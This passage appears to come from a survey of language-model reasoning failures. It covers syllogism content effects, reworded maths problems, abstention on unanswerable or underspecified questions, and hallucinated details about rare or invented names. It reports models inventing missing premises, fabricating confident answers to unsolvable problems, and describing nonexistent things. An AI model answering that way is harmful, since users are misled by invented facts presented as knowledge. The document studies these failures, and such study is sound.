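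Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins, which the experiment can't distinguish. The models may have copied human mistakes in their training text, or they may have learned that believable statements are more common, which helps them predict text.

### Newer models, with and without written steps

Bertolazzi and colleagues repeated the syllogism test on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 reasoning models. Each model answered once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. The table shows accuracy on valid arguments only.

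| Model | Immediate: believable | Immediate: absurd | With steps: believable | With steps: absurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 29% | 96% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 61% | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 90% | 99% | 87% |

Written steps removed most of the effect in most models. Qwen3-32B is an exception, perhaps because the prompt told the Qwen3 models to keep their thinking short. (For Qwen3-14B with steps, the paper elsewhere gives 95% and 92.5%, which would leave a small gap.)

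Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models, which represent text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these lists over arguments that the model judged valid and over those it judged invalid, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for validity. They computed a direction for truth in the same way, from statements that the model judged true and false. In the two models they focused on, the validity and truth directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Adding the truth direction to a model's internal state changed many of its verdicts on validity. Unlike a correlation, this shows that the overlap can cause the error.

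They then added a correction that separates the two judgments. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect (the accuracy gap between helpful and misleading content, averaged over valid and invalid arguments) from 35 points to 7. But overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable.

They conjecture, but did not test, that the two judgments overlap because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises. A model would then have seen few training examples of valid arguments with absurd conclusions.

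### New names and numbers in school arithmetic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the paired design to GSM8K, a popular set of school math word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each. They ran 25 models on these tests, including GPT-4o and an early version of o1.

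Most models scored lower on the new tests than on the original questions, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the original questions had leaked into training data, and that models imitate reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning logically.

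The variation in a model's scores between tests is poor evidence that the wording matters. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any question, whatever the names and numbers, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points. Over 50 such tests, its best score will typically exceed its worst by about 18 points, so a range of 12 or 15 points could be due to chance alone.

The drop in average accuracy is better evidence of memorisation, but it could also have another cause. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new ones. These results are not independent, because all the models took the same 100 original questions. If those happen to be slightly easier than the new versions, for instance because the numbers are rounder, nearly every model will score higher on them without having memorised anything.

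*Towards more rigorous evaluations* uses GSM-Symbolic as a case study in missing statistical analysis. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluates 20 open-weight models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. It concludes that the reported drops are often statistically weak and come partly from biases in the dataset, though it also identifies specific failures.

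In the other GSM-Symbolic experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. For example, if Tom picks 20 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and four of Tuesday's apples are green, he still has 50 apples, but a solver who thinks every number must be used might subtract the four. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, far too much to be luck, and showing the models worked examples with similar irrelevant clauses didn't help much.

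The numbers in school problems usually do matter, so a pupil might make the same mistake, but it is still a failure to work out what the question depends on. Small changes of this kind also affect later models. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, irrelevant rules sharply lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy.

### The order of the premises

The order of a set of premises doesn't affect what follows from them. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) found in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the models of the time did best when the premises came in the order the proof uses them. Other orders could lower performance by more than 30%.

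The design of the models probably contributes to the problem. Song and colleagues point to causal masking, which means the model processes each token using only the tokens before it. When it processes a rule whose conditions appear later, it can't yet connect the two. Writing out the steps should help, since the model can then restate the premises in a more useful order.

More recently, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) found that reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. That study compared one random order with another, and PROLONG also shuffles its lines, so neither study shows whether a current model would do better with the premises in proof order.

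### One queue, described in two ways

In Jiang and Zhai's main experiment, the prompt describes a queue of people with one sentence for each neighbouring pair, such as "Mia is in front of Leo". The sentences come in random order, and the question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. In a second version of each prompt, some sentences have the form "Leo is behind Mia", and the names and sentences are in a new order. The researchers made 200 pairs of prompts for each queue length, doubling from 4 to 1,024 people.

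They use "competence" to mean that a model applies a rule correctly to problems of every size and in every equivalent wording, so they count a pair as solved only if both answers are right. A single wrong answer can disprove competence in this sense, though no finite test can prove it.

GPT-4.1, answering without written reasoning, was right on 77.5% of the original questions about queues of 1,024 and about 69% of the reworded ones. It got both versions right in 56.8% of pairs, and would have done so in 53% if its errors on the two versions were unrelated. Much of the drop from 77.5% to 56.8% would therefore arise without a strong effect of wording. Any model whose errors vary from one attempt to the next can be expected to score low on pairs, whether because of the wording or randomness in picking tokens.

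Average accuracy gives clearer evidence that the wording matters. Rewriting all the sentences lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 9 points more than reshuffling alone, and GPT-5's by 11 points more, when neither used extended reasoning. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version from 93% to 71%, averaged over all lengths. This happened because it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. The same change slightly improved Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy, so the difficulty depends on how a particular model handles particular words.

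Unfamiliar words aren't always a problem either. Qwen3.5-27B got 87% right when the invented relation was "more zorbic than". With "vorpward of" and its opposite "morpward of", it got 55% right on the reworded version, even though the prompt explained that the two were opposites. The model may have relied on the familiar pattern of "more" and "less", which English speakers understand whatever word follows.

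Reasoning made a large difference. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy at different effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people: original | 4 to 1,024 people: reworded | 2,048 people: original | 2,048 people: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 67% | 68% |
| Low | 98% | 97% | 65% | 53% |
| Medium | 99% | 99% | 85% | 62% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94% | 65% |

At high effort, the wording had little effect in queues of up to 1,024 people but a large effect at 2,048. However, the rewritten sentences all concerned one end of the queue in the shorter queues, while in the longest ones they were scattered at random. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their design can't show whether the drop to 65% came from the scattering, the length or both.

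The task also doesn't require long chains of inference. The person at the front of the queue appears in only one sentence, as the one ahead of someone else, so a solver who notices this can ignore the other sentences. GPT-5.4 at high effort wrote about 15,000 reasoning tokens per question on the longest queues, but it still missed this shortcut or failed to carry it through in a third of the reworded cases.

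Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-9B on correct answers for other relations, such as order of arrival. It reached 100% on those, but this didn't carry over to "in front of" and "behind", where it stayed near 56%, barely above chance. Reinforcement learning, with a bonus for consistent answers across wordings, raised the score on these untrained terms to 81%. The two methods used different data, so the scores don't show which method works better.

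### When the prompt redefines a symbol

Engineers and mathematicians often give a familiar symbol a new meaning within a document. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow such redefinitions. They call it "semantic override" when a model keeps the usual meaning despite the new definition in the prompt.

In Boolean algebra, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". The expression AB + A′B simplifies to B. One prompt defines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify the same expression. It now means "A or B, or not A or B", which is always true, so the answer is 1. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B.

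Claude Haiku 4.5 applied that definition correctly but did not apply another, which described a NAND gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A real NAND gate outputs 0 in exactly that case, and Claude used the standard behaviour. The grading counts this as an error, although a user who writes such a definition may well have made a mistake. The most helpful reply would follow the definition and mention the conflict.

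The test has 30 prompts, each given once to each model. Claude and ChatGPT got 90% right and Gemini 80%, but only about seven of the prompts redefine something. The published percentages correspond to one semantic override each for Claude and ChatGPT and two for Gemini, a total of four in about 21 answers. These counts are uncertain because the detailed list of Gemini's errors includes more errors than its score implies.

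With so few prompts, a measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 74% to 97%, so the study can't rank the models. It also has no matched prompts with the usual definitions. Thota and colleagues give good examples of a real failure, but their data are weak evidence of how common it is.

### A cipher and the probability of the answer

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest link between reasoning errors and sparse training data. They argue that training models to predict text still affects how they perform other tasks. One of their tests uses a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A.

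Take the message "V jvyy or ynxr". To decode it, move each letter back 13 places:

1. V is the 22nd letter, and 22 − 13 = 9, which is I.
2. In "jvyy", J is the 10th letter. 10 − 13 is −3, so add 26 to get 23, which is W. The other letters give I, L and L, so the word is "will".
3. "or" becomes "be".
4. In "ynxr", Y becomes L, N becomes A, X becomes K and R becomes E, so the word is "lake".

The decoded message is "I will be lake". "I will be late" would be far more likely, but X stands for K, not T. Decoding never requires knowing which messages are likely. A program of a few lines decodes sensible and silly messages equally well.

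GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable piece of text, but only 13% when it was improbable. Studies of rare facts also find that accuracy depends on frequency, but in those studies the model may never have learned the answer. In the decoding task, the prompt contains everything the model needs to work out the answer.

Bayes' rule is one way to understand this. Suppose the model decodes the letters unreliably, and its decoding favours "lake" over "late" by 20 to 1. If "I will be late" is 1,000 times as common as "I will be lake", the combined odds are 50 to 1 in favour of "late". People reading smudged handwriting do the same thing, usually with good results. But if the letters are decoded with certainty, the frequency of the sentence no longer matters.

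This suggests that a model should do better if it decodes letter by letter and checks its work. McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 in a 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, and found that it did much better than earlier models in many cases, especially on unusual variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Reasoning training reduced the effect of probability but did not remove it, since o1 was still more accurate and used fewer reasoning tokens when the correct output was probable.

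### From lower accuracy to "the model does not reason"

Mirzadeh and colleagues take their results as support for the view that current models can't reason formally. This inference assumes that wording wouldn't affect a system that reasons, but it does affect people. Even academic mathematicians got less than half of the abstract Wason problems right in one study cited by Lampinen and colleagues, who conclude that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both humans and models.

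That seems right as a reply to the strong claim, but it doesn't show that the models reason well. People can also check their work if they have a pencil and enough time, and an assistant that shares human biases won't correct those biases in its users.

A model that ignored the logic and judged syllogisms only by whether their conclusions were plausible would reject every valid argument with an absurd conclusion and score 0% on them. Qwen2.5-7B is close to this at 29% without written steps, while Qwen3-14B with written steps scores far above that. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of errors, which matters to users, but wording still doesn't explain most of the correct answers. Even GPT-4's 13% accuracy on improbable messages is far higher than it could have achieved by guessing whole sentences.

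Small falls in accuracy may also be luck. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right and then 90 of 100 different ones, the difference has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a gap of 5 could easily be chance. Noise could also easily affect the ranking in a 2026 competition on syllogisms. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the organisers divided accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the content effect. If CE is in percentage points, an effect of one point cuts the score by 41%. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) warns that the data and metrics may not reliably separate a real content effect from noise.

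The best baseline is how often the answer changes when the identical question is asked again. Many answers can change even when overall accuracy barely does. In Jiang and Zhai's experiment, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original queues and 72% on the reworded ones, but in a third of the pairs it got exactly one version right, with 278 changes in one direction and 314 in the other. Only changes beyond the number seen between two runs of the same prompt are evidence that the wording mattered.

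## Questions with missing or false premises

In a maths problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, which makes nine sprints, or 540 metres, a week. If the problem leaves out the length of a sprint, the number of sprints is still known but the distance isn't. It would be 450 metres for 50-metre sprints and 900 for 100-metre ones. A good reply would explain this and ask how long the sprints are. A model that saw the original problem in training might well answer "540 metres", supplying the missing premise itself.

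Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, took this problem from GSM8K, the set of school problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues reworded. They say a premise is missing if the question has exactly one valid answer with the premise but not without it. In ordinary logic, deleting a premise never makes anything new provable, so the number of provable answers can only fall from one to zero, while the number of possible answers rises from one to many.

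A question with a false premise needs a different reply. The right response to "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" is that leopards don't have wings. In the syllogism tests, the solver had to accept "all canines are cats" for the sake of argument, but someone who asks about leopards presumably means real ones. Spotting a false premise also takes knowledge of the subject, so a model that misses an obscure one may have had little training data on it.

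### The third label in logic problems

Logic benchmarks such as FOLIO, a set of human-written problems in everyday English, label each conclusion as true, false or undetermined. If everyone in the choir attends rehearsals and Ana is in the choir, then "Ana attends rehearsals" is true. Without the premise that Ana is in the choir, the conclusion is undetermined, since she might be a member who attends or a non-member who doesn't.

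Deleting premises can turn "true" or "false" into "undetermined", but it can't turn "true" into "false" if the original premises are consistent, because whatever follows from some of the premises also follows from all of them. If the original answer was "true", a model that answers "false" after the deletion has therefore treated the lack of a proof as a disproof.

In the deduction tests, the best models of early 2026 rarely made this mistake when "Unknown" was one of the options, while weaker models also chose "Unknown" when they failed to find a proof.

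### How AbstentionBench works

AbstentionBench is the broadest test of whether models abstain when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled a benchmark of 20, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. They sort the questions into six scenarios:

| Scenario | Why a definite answer is wrong | A question of this kind |
|---|---|---|
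| Answer unknown | Nobody knows, and more detail wouldn't help | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won last night's match? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | Which is the most beautiful city? |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a needed fact | How far does James run, if nobody gives the length of a sprint? |
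| Underspecified intent | The question has several readings | What is the voting age? (In which country?) |

Some of the unanswerable questions were made by removing information from existing ones. In three mathematics and science datasets, problems that began with background information were cut down to the final question. In MediQ, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, all the information about the patient was removed.

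The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A second measure, precision, is the share of a model's abstentions that are appropriate. Precision was close to 100% on most datasets, so the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

Because there were so many replies to score, Kirichenko and colleagues used another model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but the final check covered only about 150 replies, which leaves a margin of error of around 5 points. The judge found 83% of the replies that people had labelled as abstentions and wrongly counted about 9% of the others as abstentions, a rate worked out from the published figures. At these rates, a measured recall of 69% would correspond to a true recall of about 81%, and a measured 46% to about 50%. This correction is rough because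 some models scored nearly 100% on one dataset, where the judge can't have missed 17% of abstentions.

The judge's prompt also includes the label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be noisy. Seeing the label could bias the judge towards it in borderline cases and make every model look better than it is.

### What the models did

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives averages over all the datasets for nine of the models. Accuracy refers to answerable questions.

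| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, built on Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |

Model size made almost no difference to recall. The largest Llama 3.1 has fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, but its recall is only 2 points higher. Question type mattered far more. Recall was nearly perfect on a set of questions about unknowable things, such as future events, and close to zero on MediQ. The answer options in MediQ may make a model more likely to pick one, but they can't be the whole explanation, because o1 abstained on 78% of the unanswerable items in another multiple-choice set, on graduate-level science.

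Questions with missing background were also the hardest in a later test on two datasets, one of which is part of AbstentionBench. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) reports that models abstained correctly on 17–42% of these questions, compared with 64–72% of questions with unknown answers.

The two reasoning models were more accurate than the models they were built on but abstained much less. Recall fell by 28 percentage points for s1.1 and 20 for DeepSeek R1 Distill. The paper's headline drop of 24% is the average of these two differences, so it is also in percentage points. Relative to the original recall, the drop is about 35%.

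Part of the drop may come from the test procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues gave the reasoning models 4,000 tokens to think and then forced them to answer. For s1.1, they did this by adding the words "Final Answer:", which may discourage the model from saying that the question has no answer.

More thinking didn't reliably improve abstention. Raising s1.1's thinking budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed flat on the unanswerable GSM8K questions and fell on another set of school problems. On the graduate-level science questions, o1's recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, and on the mathematics sets it barely changed.

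Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt (a hidden instruction that precedes the conversation) describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. A developer could easily add one. The researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but the improvement suggests that models sometimes fail to abstain because they answer by default, not because they cannot recognise the problem.

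### Which stage of training does the damage

Tülu 3 is a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, so researchers can compare the stages. Training starts from a Llama 3.1 base model. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The third is reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following tasks, with rewards for answers that a program can verify.

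The 70B model's abstention recall was 49% at the start and 57%, 67% and 66% after the three stages. For the 8B model, the figures were 44%, 43%, 53% and 51%. The average decline in the last stage is only 1 or 2 points, which is weak evidence that this kind of training is harmful, although Kirichenko and colleagues emphasise it. The first stage had a clearer effect on questions with missing background, where recall dropped sharply. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example answers included too few questions of this kind. The gains on other questions are hard to interpret because Tülu's training data included part of a dataset that AbstentionBench uses.

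The much larger drops in s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill came after training to imitate other models' written reasoning, not directly from reinforcement learning. Imitation could easily spread the habit of answering regardless. After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it abstained less often on school problems with a missing number and wrote much longer replies.

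### Long reasoning about a missing number

Fan and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and had people check that the altered problems were unsolvable. They compared the length of responses to the altered problems with the length of responses to the originals.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
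| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| s1.1 32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and most of them abstained less often than the ordinary models (though o1 had the highest abstention rate in the study on these problems). Fan and colleagues call this overthinking. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked only "What is the value of a?" and answered 2 after several minutes.

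Abstention rates depend heavily on how researchers make a problem unanswerable. o1 abstained on about 95% of the unanswerable GSM8K questions in AbstentionBench, which kept only the final question of each problem. In another study, where problems were missing a single number, it abstained on only 56%. The studies used different judges, but that probably does not explain such a large difference. A bare question about how far "he" runs is obviously incomplete, whereas a problem with one missing number looks much like a normal one. Questions that did not match the preceding story were also easy to recognize as unanswerable. Even DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84% of Fan and colleagues' mismatched items, such as a story about Paco's cookies followed by a question about how many pencils "she" has.

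The models often wrote early in their reasoning that something might be missing. On the GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95.5% of its responses, on average in the second paragraph, but it usually answered anyway. These rates are hard to interpret without the rates for solvable problems, since a model that questioned whether every problem gave enough information would score 100%.

### Evidence that models detect the problem

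In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 unsolvable mathematics problems, most adapted from contests. They instructed the models not to add assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if the information was insufficient.

One problem defined an operation a ⊗ b = a²/b and asked for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)], which equals −2/3. After Liu and colleagues deleted the definition, a model treated ⊗ as addition and answered 0.

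They call this failure a hallucinated answer. In the other failure, which they call cognitive fixation, the model keeps reasoning until it reaches the 10,000-token limit without concluding anything. Fixation was more common in all five models. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained correctly on 18% of the problems, invented something to get an answer on 29% and ran out of tokens on 53%. For Qwen3-14B, the best of the five, the figures were 52%, 17% and 31%. Most failures therefore produced no answer, which a user would at least notice, rather than a confident false one.

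Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer, to test whether the models had detected that the problems were unanswerable. When the reasoning ended in fixation, the models correctly answered "I don't know" at one or more interruptions on 53–85% of the problems, depending on the model. When it ended in an invented answer, they did so on 19–47%. Asked instead to explain why a problem was unanswerable, the models gave a correct explanation for 81–99% of the problems.

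The last result is less impressive than it looks, because the request itself reveals that the problem is unanswerable. Repeated interruptions also give the model many chances to say "I don't know". Averaged over all interruption points, it said this only 6–37% of the time when it eventually invented an answer, and 70–87% of the time when it eventually abstained correctly.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the models. This is good evidence that the internal states contain information about solvability, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe may also be responding partly to side effects such as repeated hesitation.

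### Interrupting the model

The proposed remedy uses the probe at the end of each segment of reasoning to estimate the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts an instruction that forbids assumptions and tells the model to reply "I don't know" if anything is undefined or missing. The software then ends the reasoning, and the model gives its final answer.

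The table shows the results on a test set of 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

| Model | Abstained: before | Abstained: after | Accuracy on answerable: before | Accuracy on answerable: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
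| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

These are large gains for little loss of accuracy, but they come mostly from reducing fixation. Qwen3-8B ran out of tokens on 12% of problems, down from 36%, while its share of invented answers fell only from 17% to 12%. The models also didn't always abstain for the right reason. Qwen3-14B abstained in 78% of cases but correctly identified what was wrong with the problem in only 69%.

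Both parts of the intervention matter. When Liu and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning early without inserting the instruction, the model invented answers to 30% of the unanswerable problems, more than with no intervention. Shortening the chain of thought doesn't make a model abstain unless something also makes abstaining an acceptable way to finish.

### People and newer models

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with people in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They asked participants whether questions were answerable and analysed the replies of the 83 who passed an attention check. These participants spotted unanswerable questions at well above chance, but were better at recognising answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both.

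All the reasoning models, which came from six families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters, abstained less reliably than people, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and had to choose first between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". In the fairer comparison between models, the gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained was much larger for the reasoning versions than for the ordinary versions of the same models, as in AbstentionBench.

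As a remedy, they changed the reward, training four small models with a penalty for continuing to reason after establishing whether crucial information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter, with little effect on ordinary answers. But the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence of how the models would handle unfamiliar kinds of question. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a paper on errors in tax calculations, cites other work in which abstention learned through reinforcement learning transferred poorly to new kinds of task.

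A related experiment supports the idea that the reward is a large part of the problem. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave small models partial credit for abstaining. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, this cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 points. These problems all have answers, so the models learned to recognize when a problem was too hard for them, which is different from noticing a missing premise.

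The newer tests cover fairly small open models. The closest evidence for the leading models of 2026 is their good performance on undetermined logic problems. AbstentionBench tested models that are now one or two generations old, so its scores are not suitable as estimates for current assistants.

### Documents that don't contain the answer

Many assistants search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This can supply missing facts, but the documents may be related to the question without answering it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille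 makes it sufficient.

Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted questions by this definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. In one dataset of questions that require combining several facts, it labeled the supplied documents insufficient for 55% of the questions.

Adding documents made models answer more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o changed little, from 34% to 31%. Retrieval is supposed to let models answer more questions, and many of the documents contained the answer, so some of this increase is expected. But all the models also gave wrong answers to many questions whose documents were insufficient, when they should have abstained.

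However, abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would be too strict, because models still answered 35–62% of these questions correctly. They had usually learned the answer in training, and sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

Joren and colleagues predicted which answers were wrong from the model's self-reported confidence and whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Withholding the riskiest answers raised accuracy on the remaining ones by 2–10%. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

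### Conclusions from a handful of cases

A prompt can also contain some evidence for a general rule, but too little to establish it. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if the numbers double and with 14 if the steps between them are 2, 4 and 6. The studies above provide little evidence on how models handle such inferences. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) comes closest. It pairs solvable linguistic puzzles with versions that are unanswerable because one of the examples has been deleted. But those puzzles have a definite solution once the example is restored, whereas most conclusions from a sample remain uncertain. The best reply to a question about a sample is often a guess with a stated level of confidence, and a test that only separates answers from abstentions can't score such a reply properly.

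### When an answer is better than abstaining

Many users would prefer an answer that states its assumption, such as "assuming 60-metre sprints, 540 metres", to a request for more information. Studies score such answers differently, so the same reply could pass one test and fail another. The judge in AbstentionBench counts a reply with enough caveats as an abstention, and it also accepts separate answers for each reading of an ambiguous question. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses nearly the same judge instructions but adds "making assumptions" to the behaviours that count as abstaining. Liu and colleagues forbid assumptions altogether.

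Whether an assumption helps depends on whether the user will notice it and what happens if it is wrong. Assuming the wrong sprint length does no harm. For the dog on prednisone, "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs" is safer than a dose that assumes she weighs 10 kg, and just as easy to use.

Another objection is that deleting a sentence can produce questions that nobody would ask. *EARS* (2026), a paper on systems in which several AI agents share a task, points out that artificially altered questions may not reflect real requests or the reasons those requests can't be answered. Real users usually leave out a fact because they think it's obvious or don't know that it matters. Sometimes the altered question is still answerable. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped one dataset of web searches after finding that many of its questions made sense without their context.

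Tests also contain a much higher share of unanswerable questions than most assistants are likely to receive. If 20 of 1,000 real questions are unanswerable, a model that abstains on 80% of these and on 3% of the rest will abstain correctly 16 times and unnecessarily about 29 times. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, 96% of the same model's abstentions would be correct.

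## Questions about rare facts and invented names

The question "Who was mayor of Kuressaare in 1925?" is about a real Estonian town and has one answer, but that answer may appear only once in a model's training text, or never. Researchers need to know how rare a fact is in the training text to study such questions, but most developers keep that text secret.

### Counting documents and page views

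In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues used models whose training text they could search. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Marie Curie and Warsaw for a question about where she was born. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model, got about 25% of questions right when about ten documents mentioned the pair and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The counts are rough, because a document can mention Curie and Warsaw without saying that she was born there.

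Questions about obscure subjects might also be harder for some other reason. Kandpal and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model on text from which they had deleted the documents relevant to certain questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell. This is good evidence that the number of documents itself matters. (The extreme case is a fact that appears exactly once. The singleton rate, which measures how common such facts are, is central to the statistical theory of these errors.)

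When a model's training text is secret, researchers use a proxy for how often a subject appears in it. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) used views of the subject's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions with the least viewed subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 16% right, and a far larger version of GPT-3 got only 19%. Page views can underestimate how often a subject appears if many documents mention it but few people look it up.

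Both studies measured accuracy, which counts both "I don't know" and an invented name as wrong. They are strong evidence that models lack knowledge of rare facts, but not that models make up answers about them. Later work looks at fabrication directly. For example, the study of paper authorship described earlier found that models invented more authors for papers with fewer citations.

Researchers can also ask models about things that don't exist. They then don't have to estimate how often a fact appears in the training text, and any specific detail in the reply must be made up.

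### How PhantomBench makes up its names

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 invented names from 17 lists of real ones. To invent a technical term, their program replaces half the words in a real term with words from other terms or with blends of two words. For example, it blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, it joins a common pattern to a distinctive word or phrase from another name, as in "Battle for Wagner".

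The program then searches for each name in Dolma, a public collection of web pages, academic papers, code and books with more than 2.3 trillion tokens. It discards any name that appears there in any of four capitalisation styles. This leaves 62,411 names. According to the paper's table, 36,901 are terms and 25,510 are entities (names of particular things). The paper's text gives 25,890 entities, but only the table's figure adds up to the total.

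Something missing from Dolma may still exist, since the collection ends in 2023 and can't contain everything written before then. Some of the names also have a fairly obvious meaning, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a model that explains the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has invented very little. Jung and Gonen still count any information about one of their names as hallucination unless the reply expresses enough doubt.

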